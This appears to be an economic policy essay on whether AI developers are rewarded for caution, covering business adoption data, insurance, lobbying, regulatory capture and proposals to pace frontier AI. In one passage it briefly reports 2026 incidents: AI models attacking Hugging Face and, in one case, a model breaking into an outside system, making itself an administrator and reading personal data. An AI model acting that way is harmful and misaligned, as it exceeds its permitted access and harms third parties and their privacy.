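Anthropic earns more from business customers than from app users. The research firm Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers who spent at least $100,000 brought in $26.1bn in the year to September 2026, or 74 percent of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers brought in the rest. The average large customer spent about $2.2m and the average small one about $230. Anthropic would need roughly 650,000 extra small customers to replace the $150m in lost Pentagon revenue, which is plausible after such a surge. It would need about 13 million to replace $3bn.

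Businesses as a whole did not abandon Anthropic either. Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and handles payments, tracks which AI suppliers its customers pay. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* reports that the share paying Anthropic rose from 24.4 to 30.6 percent in the month after the designation. In April it reached 34.4 percent, while OpenAI's share fell to 32.3 percent, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*.

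| Share of businesses on Ramp paying each developer | Before the designation | One month later | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24.4% | 30.6% | 34.4% |
| OpenAI | About 35% | 35.2% | 32.3% |

Ramp concluded that businesses had ignored the government's threat, but they may have done so without rewarding the refusal. Anthropic's share had already risen by a record amount the month before, and it had quadrupled over the year. Ramp counts how many firms pay, not how much, so a customer that halved its contract would not show up. Its figures also provide little evidence about defence contractors, which had the most to fear. The fairest reading is that a costly and principled refusal did not stop Anthropic's growth at a time when customers already wanted its models. The same refusal might have stopped the growth of a developer with a weaker product.

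### Buying on ability and price

According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026), Ramp's economist saw rising costs, shortages of computing power and charging by the amount of text processed as threats to Anthropic's lead. The article does not list safety among them. Uber had already used up its 2026 AI budget on Claude, according to *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption*. Firms will evidently pay a lot for a capable model, which makes it harder to show that any of the money is for caution.

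Incidents in the summer of 2026 were a harsher test of whether buyers reward caution. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had entered real outside systems during security tests. Mills describes one that found a password, made itself an administrator and read someone's personal information. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45 percent that quarter. Growth had been faster before, but Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to the quality of Anthropic's models compared with OpenAI's. Users disliked several Claude releases and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Seasonal demand may also have contributed.

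Anthropic had a weaker quarter than OpenAI, even though OpenAI's incident was the most public, which is not what we would expect if buyers had punished the companies for these incidents. This evidence is limited because Google and Meta had similar incidents, so customers who wanted a frontier model from a developer with a clean record had few alternatives. Supply also affects sales. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* points out that a developer that runs out of computing power cannot sell more, however many customers it has. Even so, the pattern fits the distinction between buyers and outsiders, because the victims of the break-ins were mostly not the companies' paying customers.

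Some American firms have gone further and adopted cheap Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees named Airbnb and DoorDash among them, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. No Chinese developer had published a frontier safety framework at METR's last count, but that does not seem to have deterred these firms.

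These firms may still care about their own safety. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers need not send its data to a supplier, and no supplier can change or withdraw the model. It may also use the cheap model only for simple tasks where mistakes do little harm. But outsiders lose some protection, because the developer of a downloaded model can neither monitor its use nor switch it off. A firm can therefore choose such a model carefully and still give no weight to what criminals might do with it.

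### Could insurers reward caution instead?

Insurance can also reward caution. An insurer that covers a developer's accidents has an interest in preventing them, and it can employ experts to inspect precautions that customers never see. If it charges careful developers less, they recover part of what they spend on safety.

According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic accident could exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, could cover. EconoTimes adds that insurers may lack the necessary expertise. Both problems weaken the incentive for caution that insurance could provide. An insurer without expertise cannot tell which developer deserves a lower premium, and in Shavell's model insurance leads to the right amount of care only if the insurer can observe the insured party's precautions.

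Insurers' limited capacity would be a problem even if they were experts. Suppose an accident would do $1tn of damage and insurers will cover the first $20bn. A precaution that cuts the yearly chance of the accident from 0.2 to 0.1 percent saves insurers $20m a year in expected claims, so they can lower the premium by at most that much. That is only 2 percent of the $1bn a year in expected damage that the precaution prevents. Insurance should reward caution much better for accidents that cost millions or a few billion dollars, such as a break-in at another company or a large data leak.

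Above the insured amount, a developer still has its own value to lose. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at about $131bn before the share sale, and its shares are worth far more. Most of a developer's value is profit that investors expect in future, which could vanish after a catastrophe, leaving little to compensate the victims. The owners would still want to protect those profits, much as a bank's owners want to protect its licence. But, as in Shavell's model, that motive stops growing once the damage exceeds what the company is worth.

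## Do AI companies want to prevent regulation or extend it to their rivals?

Customers and insurers reward AI developers little for protecting third parties, but legislators can change how much developers gain from caution. A developer may take precautions to persuade legislators that no law is necessary, or it may want a law that makes its rivals take the same precautions. The first aim should lead it to lobby against regulation and the second to lobby for it, so companies' lobbying is useful evidence of their aims.

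### Promises and the threat of law

If developers make promises in order to prevent regulation, we would expect them to promise more when a law is a credible threat and less when the threat recedes.

| Period | Threat of binding rules | Voluntary steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Congress holds hearings on AI, and the EU negotiates its AI Act | Promises to the White House; Anthropic's first safety framework |
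| 2024 | California's legislature passes SB 1047, a strict safety bill, and the governor vetoes it | Sixteen companies promise in Seoul to write frameworks |
| 2025 | President Trump revokes his predecessor's AI order; California passes the milder SB 53 | Twelve developers have frameworks by December |
| Early 2026 | SB 53 takes effect, but Anthropic complains that governments are moving slowly | Anthropic drops its promise to pause |
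| July to early December 2026 | AI agents attack outside companies, and members of Congress propose several bills | OpenAI pauses training twice; Anthropic admits outside evaluators and delays a model |

More developers published safety frameworks in 2025 even though federal pressure eased. Publishing one took little effort, and Europe and California were about to require such documents anyway. Anthropic's promise to pause was harder to keep, and it better fits the theory that companies make promises to prevent regulation. Anthropic gave it up when a federal law looked unlikely. But a company that had counted on a law to make its rivals pause too would have done the same. The companies' actions in late 2026 are just as hard to interpret, because the attack on Hugging Face gave them both political and practical reasons to act.

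Congress was still far from passing an AI law that autumn. Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Three senators also had bills, including a ban on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of them. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, senators from opposing parties, were pressing their leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

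In Lyon and Maxwell's model, even an unlikely law can make firms act if somebody would campaign for it. Many people would campaign for mandatory AI standards. On 16 September at least 18 organisations, from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, asked Senate leaders for mandatory standards set by the government and not by the companies, in a letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They called the companies' voluntary agreements progress, but said these reach only as far as the companies allow.

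Voluntary effort prevents a campaign for regulation mainly by making it not worth starting, and these groups had already started theirs. Modest promises could still sway legislators and voters, as they did in Malhotra, Monin and Tomz's experiments, especially if the whole industry made them.

### What the companies lobbied for

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote two public letters expressing mixed feelings about it. In June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that laws written before the risks were clear might have required the wrong precautions. Anthropic had therefore backed SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which required companies to disclose their safety procedures. Amodei now wanted rules closer to those for aviation, with compulsory outside testing above a computing-power threshold and a government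 power to block unsafe models.

OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. It asked California to treat companies that met federal or European requirements as complying with state rules. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, both companies welcomed it and asked for a federal law.

Federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, divided the companies more sharply. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed giving companies relief from state AI laws if they voluntarily worked with the federal government. This is a clear case of heading off regulation, since voluntary cooperation would replace binding rules. Congress then considered banning state AI laws without putting federal rules in their place. Amodei publicly opposed the ban, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

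Most of the election money favoured lighter rules. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections), started in August 2025 with more than $100m in commitments. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. The group supports one national framework instead of separate state laws, and it campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta committed tens of millions of dollars to groups of its own. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20m in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These sums date from well before the November 2026 elections, so the final totals were probably higher.

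The effort to replace state laws has since lost ground. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress on 4 December, none of which would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies, make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

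A company can also head off a strict law by helping a weaker one to pass. In the earlier pollution example, campaigners could win a law requiring 60 units of abatement, but campaigning would cost them 15, so they don't campaign once firms have abated 45 units voluntarily. A law requiring 45 units would also keep them from campaigning, and firms that worry about free-riding would prefer it to voluntary abatement because it binds all of them.

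Anthropic faced this accusation in October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim argued that stopping the release of a dangerous model might become legally harder than it is now, and that passing the bill could forestall stronger rules later.

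The draft is the best evidence that Anthropic, too, wants to limit regulation. It is hard to reconcile with the rules Amodei asked for in June, and with the even stricter ones he asked for six weeks later. The company may have written what it thought Congress would pass, or the criticism may have changed its position.

### The accusation of regulatory capture

Anthropic's calls for strict rules have drawn the opposite accusation of regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the companies it should restrain. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's worries are genuine but calls his plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". Karpf argues that Amodei wants the government to require the tests and audits that Anthropic already does, while Anthropic is winning the race. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the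 public.

Amodei acknowledges in his essays that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture. One reply is that his main rivals welcomed the September plan. Karpf himself reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, responded favourably to it, which they are unlikely to have done if they expected it to badly hurt their companies. This weakens the claim that Anthropic is trying to hurt the other leaders. The leaders could still gain as a group at the expense of smaller firms, since large CFC producers also moved together while small ones lost their business.

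A second reply is that the laws exempt small companies. SB 53 reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500m in annual revenue. But according to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that such thresholds spare them heavier compliance costs. A start-up that sells to a large developer's customers, or hopes to grow past the threshold, may have to meet the same standards.

### Whom each rule would burden

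The accusation is easier to judge rule by rule.

| Proposed rule | Who would probably bear the most |
|---|---|
| Outside testing above a threshold of computing power | Developers just above the threshold |
| Evaluators who work inside the company | Smaller frontier developers |
| Government approval before each release | Developers that publish their models' weights |
| Liability for a model's unintended actions | The leaders, which have the most to lose |
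| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next one | The leaders, whose research relies most on their own models |
| A ceiling on how far AI may exceed people | Whoever is ahead |
| Export controls on advanced chips | Chinese developers |

Rules that require testing and resident evaluators fit Karpf's description best, because complying costs roughly the same whatever a company's size. Suppose a team of evaluators costs $20m a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out to about $68bn a year, so it would spend 0.03 percent of its revenue on the team. A developer with annual revenue of $500m would spend 4 percent.

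Requiring approval before release is hardest on developers whose models anyone can download, because a regulator would have to assume that some users will remove the safeguards. Liability, by contrast, would be a much smaller threat to a start-up with few assets than to OpenAI, because, as Shavell showed, a company ignores damages it could never pay.

Waiting periods and ceilings would bind the leading companies first and might let others catch up. They would be a strange choice for a leader that wants to burden its competitors, unless it cares more about slowing a close rival than about holding back distant ones.

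American rules would barely apply to Chinese developers, except through their sales in the United States. Kennard's condition then makes a costly domestic rule less attractive to the leader, because foreign firms it doesn't cover would gain customers. Export controls, by contrast, raise costs only for Chinese developers. Amodei openly supports them, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. So Anthropic does want to raise some rivals' costs, but its stated reason is not profit.

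### What Anthropic does alone and what it wants for everyone

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) sets out a three-step plan to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic committed to only one step, giving outside evaluators such as METR the same continuing access as employees so that they can check whether the company keeps its promises. The other two, common limits among companies in democratic countries and an understanding with China, depend on others.

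*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, makes the same distinction in more detail. It lists five principles for a federal law and describes what Anthropic is already doing towards them. Anthropic had planned to start the main training of its next model in November but put it off until January, a delay of six weeks or more, so that it could improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

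| | What Anthropic does alone | What Amodei wants by law | What OpenAI proposes for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | METR has employee-like access | Compulsory testing and resident evaluators | Proof of sufficient safeguards at each threshold |
| Use of new models to build better ones | 14-day wait | Wait of 60 to 90 days | No specific rule |
| Limit on capability | Training delayed until Anthropic is satisfied | Agencies may block training or release | A ceiling relative to people, which can rise |
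| Who enforces it | Anthropic | Government agencies | Nobody named |

The waiting period is Amodei's answer to recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model speeds up work on the next. Anthropic's own version slows its progress only slightly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports METR's November finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Even if researchers had to work without AI during the wait, they would therefore lose at most about seven days of progress over 14 days, and at most 30 to 45 days over a wait of 60 to 90. The actual loss would be smaller, since they could still use the previous model.

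The six-week delay is a larger sacrifice. Amodei calls it "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a developer leads by three months, six weeks is nearly half its lead. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) reports that smaller experiments continue, and Amodei expects them to make up some of the delay, though far from all. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent early that day, so investors did not seem alarmed.

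### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

Hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and said these limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

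They suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They said only that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle but fair on the text, which gives no number that a company could exceed.

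Perplexity could also be an uneven measure of capability, because reinforcement learning can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text. A limit based on perplexity would restrict the developer that gains most from reinforcement learning the least.

Constantin reports that the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind, by contrast, credited self-improvement for the leap in its latest Gemini model.

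### Do the companies pass the tests?

A company that wants to burden its rivals should ask for rules that it already meets or can meet cheaply. Anthropic already has outside evaluators, which supports the accusation of capture. But Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted, which would most affect leaders like Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as opposing any weakening of liability. None of these three positions would give Anthropic an obvious advantage over OpenAI or Google.

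Sceptics can answer that no vote on these rules was imminent, and that a company can safely call for a strict law it does not expect to pass. On that view, the leaked October draft is a better guide to what Anthropic would accept.

Amodei also writes that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies, he says, almost always become more interested in the practice. This suggests that he wants rivals to catch up on safety, since a company that wanted to keep its advantage in recruitment would say nothing. This is Amodei's own account, but researchers could check it by asking the recruits.

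The evidence fits the race models better than it fits either accusation. In those models, a firm wants a limit that binds everyone equally because the limit makes its rivals slower and safer. Amodei wrote in September that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The wish to keep that advantage is self-interested, but it does not depend on raising rivals' costs more than one's own. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic helps cause the race it wants to slow, because its attempt to stay in the lead pushes others to go faster. Amodei admits, though, that a company can also set an example from second place.

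OpenAI's case is harder to test because its proposed limit has no number, so we can't tell how tightly it would bind the company. Its record is also mixed, since Brockman signed the call for shared limits 15 months after committing money to a group that fights state AI laws. He may have changed his mind after the incidents of 2026, or he may want only a single federal rule. Only OpenAI's position on a bill with a specific limit would settle this.

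### Why the companies do not simply agree

If every developer wants to slow the race, they could agree to do so without waiting for Congress. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a September staff meeting, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. Such an agreement faces three obstacles.

American antitrust law bans some agreements between competitors outright, such as price fixing, while courts weigh the benefits of others against their harms. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that a joint pause by AI companies could be the most useful safety measure available but could easily count as a restriction on output, a classic violation. An existing law is more lenient toward joint research, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests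 amending it to allow temporary pauses that are tied to specific dangers and subject to review. The companies could also ask the Justice Department for its opinion on a particular plan in advance.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the large AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse". The suspicion is reasonable, because rivals can profit from slowing down together even if it makes nobody safer. In the earlier example, two firms each sell 26.7 units and earn $711. If they agree to sell 20 each, the price rises from $46.67 to $60 and each earns $800. A narrow exemption with public records and outside review would answer much of this objection, but a general one would not.

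Uncertainty about the law may already have limited cooperation. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain this.

Promises to slow down are also hard to verify, and a developer will keep its promise only if it can tell whether its rivals are keeping theirs. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not whether its researchers waited 14 days before using it in their own work. Evaluators based inside the company could see that. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it. He also expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic staff they work alongside to apply for jobs at the company, which would make them reluctant to offend it.

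The White House's SI Force, a body concerned with superintelligence, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues. An auditor that the company chooses and pays may still be lenient, as New York's garages were when inspecting their customers' cars. The SAFE AI draft would avoid this by using government evaluators.

Developers outside the reach of American regulation are the hardest problem. If so many firms are competing that winning is no longer worthwhile, all of them would gain from a shared limit, but American developers would fear being overtaken if it left out Chinese ones. Amodei thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and wants export controls to protect it. The controls may allow time for a slowdown in the United States, but they also give Chinese developers a reason to distrust an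 American proposal for joint limits. So far the two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.
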